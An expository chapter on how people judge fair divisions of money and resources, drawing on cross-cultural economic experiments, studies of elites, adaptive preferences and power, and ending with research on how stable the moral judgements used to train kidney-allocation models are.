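Barr and colleagues suspect that societies also differ in how they regard revenge, with the Gusii more in favour of it than most. A few cases need more local explanations. Four Sursurunga responders would accept only the whole sum and said afterwards that they wanted "all or nothing". Their neighbours knew them as difficult people who might retaliate with sorcery, so they may have been protecting that reputation. The Maragoli had recently suffered a severe drought, and the long sessions had made some of them angry by the time they played the ultimatum game.

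Barr and colleagues conclude that differences in how much people value equality explain most of the variation. That seems right as a description of offers, but gifts alone can't show whether an α of 16.7 means that the Sanquianga find inequality very unpleasant or that nearly all of them agree the money should be split evenly. α also doesn't explain why some societies have higher values than others. In the 2001 round, Henrich and colleagues found that people's behaviour varied with how much their society traded in markets and how much its members gained from cooperating, but not with individual characteristics. This is a useful clue, but the study covered only fifteen societies, too few to establish a cause.

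### Dividing other people's earnings in 60 countries

A person who gives little in a dictator game may be selfish or may think that a small gift is fair. Researchers can separate these motives by asking people to divide money between others. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fairness Across the World* with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, whom the polling company Gallup interviewed in 2018. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026.

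Each respondent made one decision about a real pair of workers who had done a job online. One worker had earned $6 and the other nothing. Almås and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of three versions:

- Luck: a lottery had decided who got the $6. The respondent could leave the division at 6/0 or change it to 4.50/1.50 or 3/3.
- Merit: the more productive worker had got the $6. The options were the same.
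- Costly redistribution: a lottery had decided, but half of any money moved was lost. The options were 6/0, 3.60/1.20 and 2/2.

*Fairness Across the World* compares the answers by dividing the gap between the two workers' payments by the total. For two people, this gives the same ranking as the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Leaving the split at 6/0 scores 1, the middle option scores 0.5 and an equal split scores 0. In draft results that Almås, Cappelen and colleagues presented under the same title in 2020, respondents accepted 0.26 more inequality on this scale when it came from merit than when it came from luck. Making redistribution costly raised the inequality they accepted by only 0.05. Most people who wanted to equalise the money were apparently willing to lose a third of it to do so.

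Three views of fairness could explain these choices. Suppose Ann packs 30 boxes and Ben packs 10, but by chance the firm pays Ann $1 a box and Ben $9, so Ann earns $30 and Ben $90. An egalitarian would give each of them $60. A meritocrat, who accepts inequality due to performance but not to luck, would give Ann $90 and Ben $30, in proportion to the boxes they packed. A libertarian, in this literature, accepts inequality from either source as long as the procedure was fair, and would leave them with what they earned.

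A single choice doesn't show which view a respondent holds, because someone who splits the lottery money evenly may be an egalitarian or a meritocrat. In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) explain how to work out what share of a country's population holds each view. If 30 per cent of the merit group split the money evenly, 30 per cent of the population are egalitarians. If 40 per cent of the luck group leave some inequality, 40 per cent are libertarians. The other 30 per cent must be meritocrats, who accept inequality in the merit version and reject it in the luck version. This method works because random assignment makes the groups alike, and it assumes that nobody accepts inequality from luck but rejects it from merit.

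Countries differ most over inequality caused by luck. The table ranks six countries by how much inequality their people accepted, from 1 (least) to 60 (most), and by how much the source of the inequality affected what they accepted, with 1 for the largest effect. The rankings come from the 2020 draft, so the published ones may differ slightly.

| Country | Inequality accepted from luck | Inequality accepted from merit | Difference made by the source |
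|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 | 1 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 11 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 58 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 60 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 59 |

Bangladesh and China both have few meritocrats, but for different reasons. The Chinese mostly leave the money with whoever has it. Bangladeshis accept less inequality from merit than people in any other country, so many more of them are egalitarians. Canadians accept almost as little inequality from luck as Norwegians but much more from merit. A single weight on inequality for each country, like Barr and colleagues' α, would hide both contrasts because it doesn't depend on how the inequality arose.

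An earlier experiment compared the United States and Norway in more detail. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in every version. Almås and colleagues report that the two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had many more libertarians and far fewer egalitarians. Americans weren't more worried about waste, since making redistribution costly had no significant effect on their choices.

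Richer countries have a larger share of meritocrats. The correlation between that share and the logarithm of national income per person is 0.62, so income statistically accounts for a little under 40 per cent of the variation between countries. Almås and colleagues also say that richer people within a country tend to be more meritocratic, but in the draft results, rich and poor respondents accepted almost the same amount of inequality overall. Both findings can hold because a meritocrat accepts less inequality than a libertarian when luck is the source and more than an egalitarian when merit is. Averaging the luck and merit versions together would therefore make income seem hardly to matter.

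Some of the differences between countries may come from how people understood the task. Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists who ran the study, says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that some cultures don't believe in luck, because they see a meaning in everything that happens. A respondent who thinks the lottery winner was meant to win might leave him the $6 without being a libertarian in Almås and colleagues' sense. Others may have thought it wasn't their place to interfere with a stranger's pay. The study is convincing evidence that people in China and Norway make different choices when given the same information, but weaker evidence that they have different principles.

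### Fairness views and beliefs about the rich

Outside an experiment, nobody tells people whether a fortune came from luck or merit. Someone who says the government should tax the rich more may be an egalitarian, or a meritocrat who thinks the rich were lucky.

To separate fairness preferences from beliefs about the causes of inequality, Almås and colleagues told respondents the source of the inequality in the experiment, then asked them about inequality in their own country. Respondents rated how far they agreed with various statements about a main reason the rich are richer, such as harder work, more luck, better family opportunities or greater selfishness. Worldwide, the most common response was to disagree strongly that hard work was a main reason and to agree strongly that family opportunities were. In the 2020 draft, people's beliefs were uncorrelated with their choices in the experiment,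 but both helped predict whether they wanted the government to reduce inequality.

A developer who inferred a single preference for equality from people's views on taxation would misread both. Suppose she asks four people about a tax on large fortunes.

| Fairness view | Belief about the rich | Tax the rich more? | After learning that most fortunes are inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meritocrat | They worked harder | No | Yes |
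| Libertarian | They were lucky | No | No |
| Meritocrat | They were lucky | Yes | Yes |
| Egalitarian | They worked harder | Yes | Yes |

Her data would group the first two people together and the last two together. After the news about inheritance, she would think that the first person's taste for equality had increased, though only that person's belief had changed. If the developer then used the data to divide a bonus between two employees whose output is known, she would treat the two meritocrats differently, even though both would give more to the more productive employee. A score based on attitudes to taxation would also bring beliefs about how people get rich into decisions about who should get a kidney, where they are irrelevant.

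A 2005 model by the economists Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos shows how differences in beliefs alone could give Europe and the United States very different welfare states, even if they had the same principle of fairness. Everyone in the model is a meritocrat. If people think luck determines income, they vote for high taxes, which discourage effort, so luck does play a large part. If they think effort determines income, they vote for low taxes and work harder, which makes that belief true as well. But Americans and Norwegians still divided money differently when Almås and colleagues told them exactly where it had come from, so beliefs may explain part of the difference in policy between the two countries, but not all of it.

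Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden show that when people have only partial information, meritocrats who reason badly about evidence can look like egalitarians or libertarians. For example, suppose that luck decides most of the bonuses in a firm. A meritocrat who forgets this may treat a bonus as proof of good work and let the employee keep it, as a libertarian would. If she ignores good evidence that the employee earned his bonus, she may divide it equally, as an egalitarian would. Managers rarely know exactly why one employee did better than another, so a study of their real decisions could misclassify many meritocrats.

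Beliefs about the rich may also accurately reflect local conditions. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis*, find that people see inequality as more unfair, and support redistribution more strongly, when they think the rich got rich by being selfish. This belief is more common in countries with more corruption. A woman who holds it because officials in her town sell building permits might well change her mind about the rich if they stopped, without changing her view of what is fair.

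### How people come to hold different views

Almås and colleagues randomly assigned the source of inequality, so they can claim that telling people a gap came from merit rather than luck causes them to accept more of it. They can't make a similar causal claim about national income or institutions, because they couldn't randomly assign people to countries. Living under meritocratic institutions may persuade people that merit is fair, or people who already think so may vote for such institutions. The same problem applies to the finding that people in more unequal countries accept more inequality.

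The division of Germany comes closer to an experiment, because East Germans did not choose communism out of an existing preference for redistribution. East and West Germans lived in one country until 1945, and East Germans then spent 45 years under a communist state that redistributed heavily. *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)*, by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), compared the two groups after reunification. East Germans wanted the state to do more to provide for people, even after allowing for differences in income and other economic incentives. The difference was largest among older people, who had spent longest under communism. It was shrinking, and the paper estimated that it would take one or two generations to disappear.

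The difference in attitudes between East and West Germans is the best evidence in this section that national institutions change people's attitudes, as the theory of endogenous preferences predicts. Migration may account for some of it, since many people who disliked communism left for the West before 1961, which would have made the remaining population more favourable to the state. But the shrinking of the difference after reunification is harder to explain by migration alone. The survey questions were about what the state should do, so the answers may show that East Germans held a different view of fairness, a different belief about why people become poor, or both.

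Randomised studies of children give firmer evidence about smaller changes. In one US study described by Almås and colleagues, researchers randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to a full-time preschool, a programme that taught parents to teach them at home, or neither. More than two years after the programmes ended, the children who had gone to preschool were more egalitarian than the control group. A study of young women in Kenya, by contrast, found some evidence that doing better at school after an educational programme made them more meritocratic. So schooling can change a person's view of fairness, but not always in the same direction.

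Norwegian children seem to go through both stages. Most are egalitarians in the fifth grade, and most are meritocrats from the seventh grade onwards. Almås and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from this comparison whether the change comes from brain development, culture or years of getting marks for performance. Comparing children in several countries helps, because children of the same age don't all grow up with the same rules.

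In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues let one child in a pair accept a division of sweets or reject it, in which case neither child got any. In all seven societies, children at some age began to reject divisions that gave them less than the other child. Older children in only three of the societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also rejected divisions that gave them more. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, an aversion to being behind (α) may develop nearly everywhere, while an aversion to being ahead (β) seems to depend much more on where a child grows up. The children weren't randomly assigned to their upbringings, so the study can't show which part of an upbringing matters.

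Bailey House, Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether children learn such rules from the people around them. In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, they studied adults and children in eight societies. How much adults shared depended on what other people in their society judged to be correct. The researchers also gave children different messages about which choice was right. Children became more responsive to these messages in middle childhood, at much the same ages in every society, and their sharing began to differ between societies during the same period.

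Adults also set examples by how they treat children. In a follow-up study in China and Norway, adults decided whether to equalise rewards between two children, some as young as five. Tungodden told Science Norway that Chinese adults accepted inequality due to luck between five-year-olds almost as readily as between adults, while Norwegian adults' acceptance of it between children was close to zero. This is evidence of what children in the two countries are likely to see adults do, and only indirectly of what the children come to think.

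House and colleagues' results make a universal capacity to learn norms more plausible. Such a capacity is compatible with large differences between societies, since a child who has it could learn to split evenly in Sanquianga and to keep more in a Hadza camp. But it doesn't explain why the adults in the two places had different norms. Different institutions probably explain some of that, as they seem to in Germany. A child may also learn local beliefs along with local norms, for instance that hard work is usually rewarded, and a researcher who only counts how many sweets she shares can't tell whether she has learned a norm or a belief.

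## Evidence that power and social position shape what people call fair

A child who learns to share sweets may learn a rule that favours nobody, but other rules favour the people who were able to set them. Showing that power has shaped what people call fair takes different evidence from showing that upbringing has.

Suppose two neighbourhoods share 100 hours of home care a week. Nurses visit both and find that each needs 50 hours, but Hillside's residents ask for 60 and Millbrook's ask for 40. A system that satisfies stated requests would meet both in full, so its records would show no sign of a problem.

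Power could produce these requests in at least three ways. People in Hillside may be used to getting their way and so have come to believe that a rule that suits them is fair. People in Millbrook may have lowered their claims because they have never received much. Or people in Millbrook may think 50 is fair but ask for 40 because the council has ignored larger requests or its form doesn't allow them. In the third case, power has changed what people say and receive without changing anyone's idea of fairness.

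### Elites and equality

Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and Markovits (2015), in *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite*, compared 208 Yale Law School students, many of whom would go on to powerful jobs, with 309 people from a broadly representative American sample. Participants divided real money with an anonymous stranger. For each dollar a participant gave up, the stranger sometimes received only 10 cents and sometimes as much as $10 (Fisman and Markovits, Slate, 2015).

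Varying the price of giving separates a concern for equality from a concern for efficiency, meaning the total that both people receive. If each dollar given up provides the other person with $10, a woman with $11 who wants equal payoffs gives up $1, which leaves both with $10. If each dollar provides only 10 cents, she gives up $10, which leaves both with $1. A woman who cares only about the total gives up everything in the first case and nothing in the second. A selfish person keeps the $11 both times.

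Yale Daily News reported that, by this measure, 79.8 per cent of the law students favoured efficiency over equality, compared with 49.8 per cent of the general sample. The students were also about twice as likely to be selfish. Party loyalty is an unlikely explanation, since Democrats outnumbered Republicans among them by more than ten to one. Efficiency-minded students were also more likely to take jobs in the private sector, and equality-minded students in non-profit organisations, according to The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015).

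The claim about selfishness has not held up well. Nax and colleagues (2021), in *Are elites really less fair-minded?*, point out that the original researchers had elites play interactive versions of the game and everyone else play standard dictator games. When both groups played the standard version, Nax and colleagues found no significant class differences, and any differences ran in the opposite direction. A related claim, that high inequality makes richer people less generous, is also in doubt. FORRT's register of replications lists one attempt to repeat the original study, which failed (*High economic inequality leads higher-income individuals to be less generous*).

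The evidence on inequality and efficiency is better, because later researchers asked people to divide money between others. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) had 271 Cornell MBA students divide $6 between two workers, one of whom had won all of it. On Almås and colleagues' inequality scale, where 0 is an even split and 1 leaves everything with the winner, the students averaged 0.43 when a coin toss had decided the winner, compared with an average of 0.29 across four representative American samples. For $6, these figures correspond to splits of about $4.29 to $1.71 for the students and $3.87 to $2.13 for the general public.

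When the more productive worker had won, the gap between the students (0.61) and the public (0.57) was much smaller. So the MBA students differed from other Americans mainly in letting lucky winners keep more. The students also left 0.21 more inequality when half of any money moved was lost, while representative samples of Americans barely respond to such a cost. The public's figures come from separate studies, so some of the difference may be due to how those studies recruited people and asked the question.

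None of these students could gain from their decision, so self-interest can't explain it directly. They may have generalised from their own prospects, since 91 per cent wanted managerial jobs, or people who accept inequality may be more likely to go to business school. Cohn, Jessen and colleagues found that wealthy Americans also redistribute less between workers than the rest of the population, but that this is mainly true of those who acquired their wealth rather than being born into it. If wealthy people simply favoured rules that protect their wealth, heirs should accept more inequality too, since they have as much to lose from redistribution.

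Training can also change such preferences. Yale randomly assigns law students to their first-term teachers, some of whom teach law through economics and others through philosophy or history. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009), in *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, used this assignment to study 66 students. Those taught by an economist put more weight on both efficiency and their own payoff than those taught by someone from the humanities. The sample is small, and the researchers had to make exceptions to their rule for classifying teachers. Still, because assignment was random, the difference can't be explained by students who already cared about efficiency choosing the economists. An institution that trains future judges and officials may therefore influence what they regard as a fair trade-off, even if nobody intends to protect the rich.

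### Believing that a larger share is fair

A person with something to gain can take more than she thinks is fair, or she can persuade herself that more is fair. In *Fair Shares*, Konow (2000) designed a dictator game to distinguish between the two. Students worked in pairs, with each student preparing ten letters for mailing, and the experimenter credited the two students at different rates. For example, if one earned 75 cents a letter and the other 25 cents, their joint account held $10. The dictator, who was the better-paid student, read in the instructions that the difference in rates was completely arbitrary.

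Konow thinks most people would regard $5 each as fair here, because both students prepared ten letters and neither could influence the rate. In his model, the dictator chooses both how much to take and what to believe:

utility = value of the money taken − discomfort at taking more than she believes is fair − cost of believing something other than her honest view.

For example, suppose a dictator honestly thinks $5 is fair, and each dollar she takes is worth 1 to her. Her discomfort is half the square of the difference between what she takes and what she believes is fair, and the effort of self-deception is half the square of the difference between that belief and $5. If she keeps her honest view, she does best by taking $6, which is worth 6 − 0.50 = 5.50 to her. She does better by persuading herself that $6 is fair and taking $7, which is worth 7 − 0.50 − 0.50 = 6. If self-deception takes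 twice as much effort, she believes $5.50 is fair and takes $6.50. An instruction that makes excuses harder to find can therefore reduce what people take, even if they care about money and fairness as much as before.

Konow measured the honest view by having other participants divide a pair's money for a fixed fee. He measured the dictator's belief by having her divide money between two strangers who had earned the same rates as she and her partner. Suppose the participants on a fixed fee would give her $5, but she takes $7 for herself and later gives $6 to the stranger in her old position. She seems to believe that $6 is fair, so one of her two extra dollars is self-deception and the other is selfishness that she recognises.

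Konow ran the experiment with 360 participants and concluded that self-deception accounts for a substantial part of unfair behaviour. *Do I Really Want to Know?* later reported choices that fit his explanation. The second decision is an imperfect measure of belief, because a dictator who has just explained her choice on a questionnaire may repeat it to look consistent. Konow thinks his method is more likely to underestimate self-deception than to overestimate it.

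The Yale experiment with randomly assigned teachers supports a similar conclusion. In one version, the computer labelled certain divisions with the fairness ideal each one satisfied, such as making the total as large as possible. Students chose the labelled divisions more often, but they applied the ideals selectively, in ways that served their own interests. People who know several accepted principles of fairness can appeal to whichever one benefits them most in a given case.

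### The same norm from different roles

Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, found that dictators and recipients did not describe the norm differently, though one might expect them to if having power distorts people's judgement of what is fair. They recruited 114 students at Maastricht University. A third only rated the actions in a dictator game over €10, using Krupka and Weber's method. The others played the game first, half as dictators and half as recipients, and then rated the same actions. Each person could earn €10 by matching the rating of another participant in the same role.

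| Dictator / recipient | Outsiders' rating | Dictators' rating | Recipients' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 / €0 | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| €8 / €2 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| €6 / €4 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| €5 / €5 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| €0 / €10 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

The groups' ratings did not differ statistically significantly for any of the eleven possible divisions. Dictators only had to match other dictators to earn the bonus, so they could all have earned it by agreeing that keeping €8 was fine, but they rated it almost as harshly as everyone else did. With 38 people in each role, a small bias could have gone undetected, but the results make a large one unlikely.

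Erkut and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Rustichini and Villeval, who asked people what they themselves thought was fair before and after playing several games. People who had acted against their first opinion tended to revise it to fit what they had done. Both findings can be true, because a dictator who keeps €8 may decide that this was reasonable in her case while knowing that others would disapprove. In terms of Krupka and Weber's function, her position has changed her private judgement but not N, the group's shared rating of the action.

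Konow, Saijo and Akai (2020) conclude in *Equity versus Equality* that well-informed people largely agree about when to reward contributions and when to divide equally, but differ in how willing they are to follow these rules. People who had met their recipients divided more equally with them and behaved more selfishly towards outsiders.

This gives the council a reason to ask both neighbourhoods how residents in general would judge a request for 60 hours, as well as how many hours they want. But the Maastricht experiment is weak evidence about lasting power, such as a landlord's, because the dictators held their position for only a few minutes.

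### Lowered claims

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people form by coming to want less when they have fewer options. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's tastes change without his noticing, whereas a Stoic might deliberately train himself to want less. Elster objected to utilitarianism on the grounds that if satisfying wants is the standard of justice, a society can apparently become more just by teaching its poorer members to want less.

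Amartya Sen described a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, that asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows in that society were generally more deprived. Allocating doctors by these answers would have sent most of them to the men. The survey can't show whether the women had stopped noticing poor health or thought it improper to mention it.

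In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in an Indian brick kiln who did heavy work for less pay than men and had no chance of promotion. One of them, Jayamma, didn't protest because she saw this as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that governments need a standard other than satisfaction, and proposes a list of capabilities that everyone should have, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

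Experiments on pay show lowered claims more directly. In 1984, Brenda Major, Dean McFarlin and Diana Gagnon asked men and women to pay themselves what they thought was fair for the same work. The women paid themselves less than the men did, but only when they had no information about what others had taken. When John Jost repeated part of this with Yale undergraduates in 1997, the women paid themselves 18 per cent less than the men, although independent judges saw no difference in the quality of their work. These women were not poor, and nobody had told them to ask for less. The 1984 result suggests that they lacked a good basis for comparison.

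Jost and Mahzarin Banaji had proposed a more ambitious explanation in 1994. According to their system justification theory, people are motivated to see their society as fair, even when it treats them badly. Jost and colleagues later argued that disadvantaged people may sometimes defend the system more strongly than anyone else, because depending on arrangements they consider unjust is uncomfortable. In five American surveys published in 2003, they found several results that fit this claim. For example, people on low incomes were more likely to say that large differences in pay are necessary to make people work hard.

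A much larger test did not support the stronger claim that disadvantaged people are more likely than others to see the system as legitimate. In *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (2013), Mark Brandt used American and international surveys with 151,794 respondents. On average, low-status respondents saw the system as about as legitimate as others did, or as less legitimate. Some disadvantaged people do defend arrangements that harm them, and people may still have a general motive to justify the system. But a developer can't assume that people have accepted their position just because they are disadvantaged.

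Fairness views seem to matter about as much to poorer people's politics as to richer people's. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, classified 1,975 Americans by how they divided money between two workers, and then asked about policies such as universal health care. Egalitarians supported redistribution more than libertarians did by 0.84 standard deviations among people with lower incomes and by 0.86 among people with higher incomes. In the sample as a whole, support differed by only 0.46 standard deviations between the highest and lowest income brackets. Harrs and Sterba found the same pattern in five European countries. Only 104 of their American respondents were libertarians, so the comparison between income groups is less precise than the similar figures suggest. Fairness views could also matter equally to rich and poor even if the two groups tended to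 hold different ones. Almås and colleagues report that richer people within a country tend to be more meritocratic.

The philosopher Serene Khader gives a further reason for caution in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She accepts that deprivation can lead people to prefer things that are bad for them, but warns outsiders against concluding that such people can't think for themselves. Many apparently adaptive preferences are sensible bargains. A woman who gives her husband the larger portion of food may believe that she deserves less, or she may know that the household depends on his wages and that he will hit her if she takes more. In the second case, she needs an income of her own or somewhere safe to go, not different values, and a programme to raise her self-esteem would leave her with the same options.

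### Enforcement and options

People can share a norm that protects only some of them. Karla Hoff, Mayuresh Kshetramade and Ernst Fehr (2011), in *Caste and Punishment*, studied this with a three-player game in villages in northern India. The first player could send 50 rupees to the second. If he did, the experimenter tripled the money, which left the second player with 200 rupees, including 50 of his own. The second player could then return 100 or keep everything. The third player had a separate sum and could spend from it to punish the second, who lost 10 rupees for every 2 spent.

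Low-caste third players were much less willing than high-caste ones to punish a second player who kept everything when the victim belonged to the third player's own caste. Differences in wealth, education and political participation didn't account for the gap. Because people are born into their caste, the researchers could also rule out the possibility that people who like to punish had joined the higher castes. They couldn't tell which part of belonging to a caste mattered. Low-caste villagers may have learned from experience that retaliation is dangerous, while some high castes have a tradition of defending their honour.

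In either case, someone who cheats a low-caste victim is likely to be punished less. Even if both castes said in a survey that the second player ought to return the money, low-caste villagers would have less reason to expect others to follow that norm when dealing with them. On Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a norm only if they expect others to, so weak enforcement could eventually weaken the norm itself. Hoff and colleagues' experiment doesn't test whether this happens.

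Power over the options is harder to study in a game, because the experimenter sets them. The best-known evidence comes from politics. Preuss and colleagues cite Gilens and Page, who found that whether a policy was adopted in the United States depended strongly on support from business groups and the richest tenth, and was unrelated to what the average citizen wanted. Preuss and colleagues also cite a comparison across countries in which the preferences of people on low incomes predicted redistribution better than those of the rich, so elites don't control the options everywhere. Where they do, a citizen's choice between two policies doesn't show that she prefers either one to the policies that never reached a vote.

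### When to discount a preference

None of this means the council should ignore what Millbrook asks for, because someone with power can help shape a preference without making it mistaken. Discounting a preference requires evidence that a particular influence has made it a poor guide to what the person needs or would claim in better conditions.

The council could look for such evidence by changing one condition at a time. It could show Millbrook's residents what the nurses found and what Hillside receives, as Major and colleagues showed people what others had taken. If the request rises from 40 to 50 after they see this, the residents probably lacked a basis for comparison. If it rises only when they can ask anonymously, they were probably afraid of the consequences. If it stays at 40 in both cases, they may have relatives who help at weekends, in which case the nurses have overestimated how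 much paid care they want.

A changed answer doesn't prove distortion by itself. Residents who see that Hillside asked for 60 may ask for 60 too, only because they have just seen that number. The council would have a stronger case for distortion if the residents gave reasons for the new figure and still stood by it some months later. It should also put the same questions to Hillside. Writers on adaptive preferences have concentrated on deprived people, but Konow's results suggest that people with a favourable position and a convenient excuse also need scrutiny.

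Having outsiders with nothing to gain judge the answers removes one source of bias, but the MBA students had nothing to gain either, and they left coin-toss winners with more than most Americans would. The definition of impartiality also affects the result. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, compared outside spectators, people choosing without knowing which position they would occupy, and "ideal observers" with neither a stake nor information about their own position in society. The ideal observers proposed significantly more equal divisions than the other two groups. A panel that decides whose preferences are distorted should therefore include people from both neighbourhoods and publish its reasons, so that residents can challenge them.

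The risk of paternalism also depends on how the council acts on its judgement. A mistake does little harm if the council offers Millbrook 50 hours and lets residents turn some down. But if it makes them accept visits they don't want, or gives their votes less weight because deprivation may have affected their thinking, it takes away more of the little power they have.

Doing nothing can still favour Hillside, however. If the supply falls to 80 hours and the system cuts every request by a fifth, Hillside gets 48 hours, or 96 per cent of what it needs, while Millbrook gets 32, or 64 per cent. If a developer scores the system by how many requested hours it delivers, even an equal split of the full 100 hours would score worse than the original 60 and 40, because Hillside would get ten hours fewer than it requested and Millbrook ten more. This would reward the system for moving those ten hours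 back to Hillside, whether or not anyone in Millbrook wanted to give them up.

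## Repeated surveys of the judgements used to train allocation models

Developers of allocation models usually survey people once, fit a model to the answers and treat the result as what those people value. This assumes that someone who would choose a parent of two to receive a kidney on Monday would make the same choice on Thursday if nothing relevant had changed. Several researchers have tested this assumption by showing people the same pairs of patients again over a week or two.

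### How a model learns weights from choices

In a typical survey, a respondent reads short descriptions of two patients and chooses which of them should get the only available kidney. She does this for dozens of pairs. The standard model assumes that she gives each feature of a patient, such as age or years on the waiting list, a weight β. The weights and the differences between the patients determine how likely she is to choose patient A:

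ln(P(A) / P(B)) = sum over all features of β × (A's value − B's value).

If d is the sum on the right, then P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Suppose her weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.6 for each dependent child. If patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, but B has one more child than A, then d is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and she chooses A with a probability of 0.60. If B has two more children than A, d is −0.2 and the probability falls to 0.45. The developer can't see her weights, so a computer searches for the ones that make her actual choices as probable as possible.

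The model uses one set of weights for all of a participant's answers, however far apart she gave them. Suppose that in one session she thinks children need their parents, and her weight on each dependent is +1. By the next session she has decided that this is unfair to childless patients, and her weight is −1. If patient A has one more child than patient B and they are otherwise alike, she chooses A with a probability of 0.73 in the first session and 0.27 in the second. A model that pools the two sessions gives dependents a weight of 0 and predicts 0.5, which is wrong for both sessions and is the same prediction it would make for someone who has never cared about dependents.

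A person's answers can change even if her weights are fixed, because the model gives only the probability of each answer. Someone who chooses A with a fixed probability of 0.73 will give different answers on two occasions 39 per cent of the time. To show that her weights have changed, a researcher needs evidence that the probabilities have changed.

### Ten sessions over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. They ran the survey twice and analysed the responses of people who had answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first run and 52 in the second. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time to make the pairs harder to recognise.

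In one of these pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no dependents. The two also differed in weight and in how much they could work. About 53 per cent of all answers favoured A. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that favoured the patient she chose more often, and on this pair it averaged 86 per cent. Someone who tossed a coin for each of twenty presentations would average about 59 per cent. So the near-even split came mostly from disagreement between people, and much less from individuals changing their answers.

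Respondents departed from their usual answer 10 to 14 per cent of the time on the four pairs that divided people, although the paper's abstract gives the upper end as 18 per cent. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed from the start, the figure was about 1 per cent or less. Only five of the 52 people in the larger survey answered all six repeated pairs the same way every time.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched about 80 per cent of the time, and those from models of two different people about 74 per cent. This small gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while each single-session model was fitted to only about 60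 answers and would have varied even if the person's judgements had not.

To allow for this, the researchers simulated a respondent who always followed the same rules, such as choosing whoever had waited longer and, in a tie, whoever had more dependents. Models of the simulated respondent's separate sessions agreed about 88 per cent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between this figure and the 80 per cent for real respondents as evidence that real people change how they decide. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the simulated respondent never made mistakes or was inconsistent in close cases. A respondent with fixed weights who chose with the probabilities in the formula would probably have scored below 88 per cent too.

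### A larger survey and a test for drift

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 1,410 participants, eight patient features and up to five sessions, about two days apart. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. The results cover only the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and people who keep returning may well be more careful than those who drop out.

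Participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Models of the same person's answers in different sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). This is weak evidence that people's weights changed, but it is better evidence than the changed answers, because random wavering would reduce agreement equally whether the sessions were two days or a week apart.

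People with less stable judgements were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared each participant with the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of the models of their separate sessions. When they trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a single GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

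Much of this gap is unavoidable. If someone chooses A 80 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts A will still be wrong 20 per cent of the time. But among the least stable people, in three of the four sessions tested, models trained on one session tended to do worse the more questions people had answered since then. A constant level of noise would not cause that, so some of these people's weights do seem to have drifted within little more than a week. The surveys were too short to show how far the weights would drift over the years that a kidney programme might use the model.

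### Inattention and hard cases

Some changed answers are surely slips. Both surveys discarded sessions in which people failed attention checks, so their figures leave out the worst inattention, and a developer who skips such checks should expect more of it. In the larger of the two 2024 surveys, participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on the pair described above, compared with 9.1 for their usual answers. Careless clicking would more likely have been quick. A developer can deal with the remaining slips by asking important questions more than once and using a fitting method that tolerates some wrong answers.

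Hard cases explain more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues added up each person's weights for each of the two patients and found that people's answers were less stable when the totals were close (for the pairs that divided people, stability had a correlation of 0.43 with the size of the gap). People's weights could therefore have stayed fixed even when their answers changed. The instability is still awkward for developers, because close calls best reveal how someone trades one feature against another.

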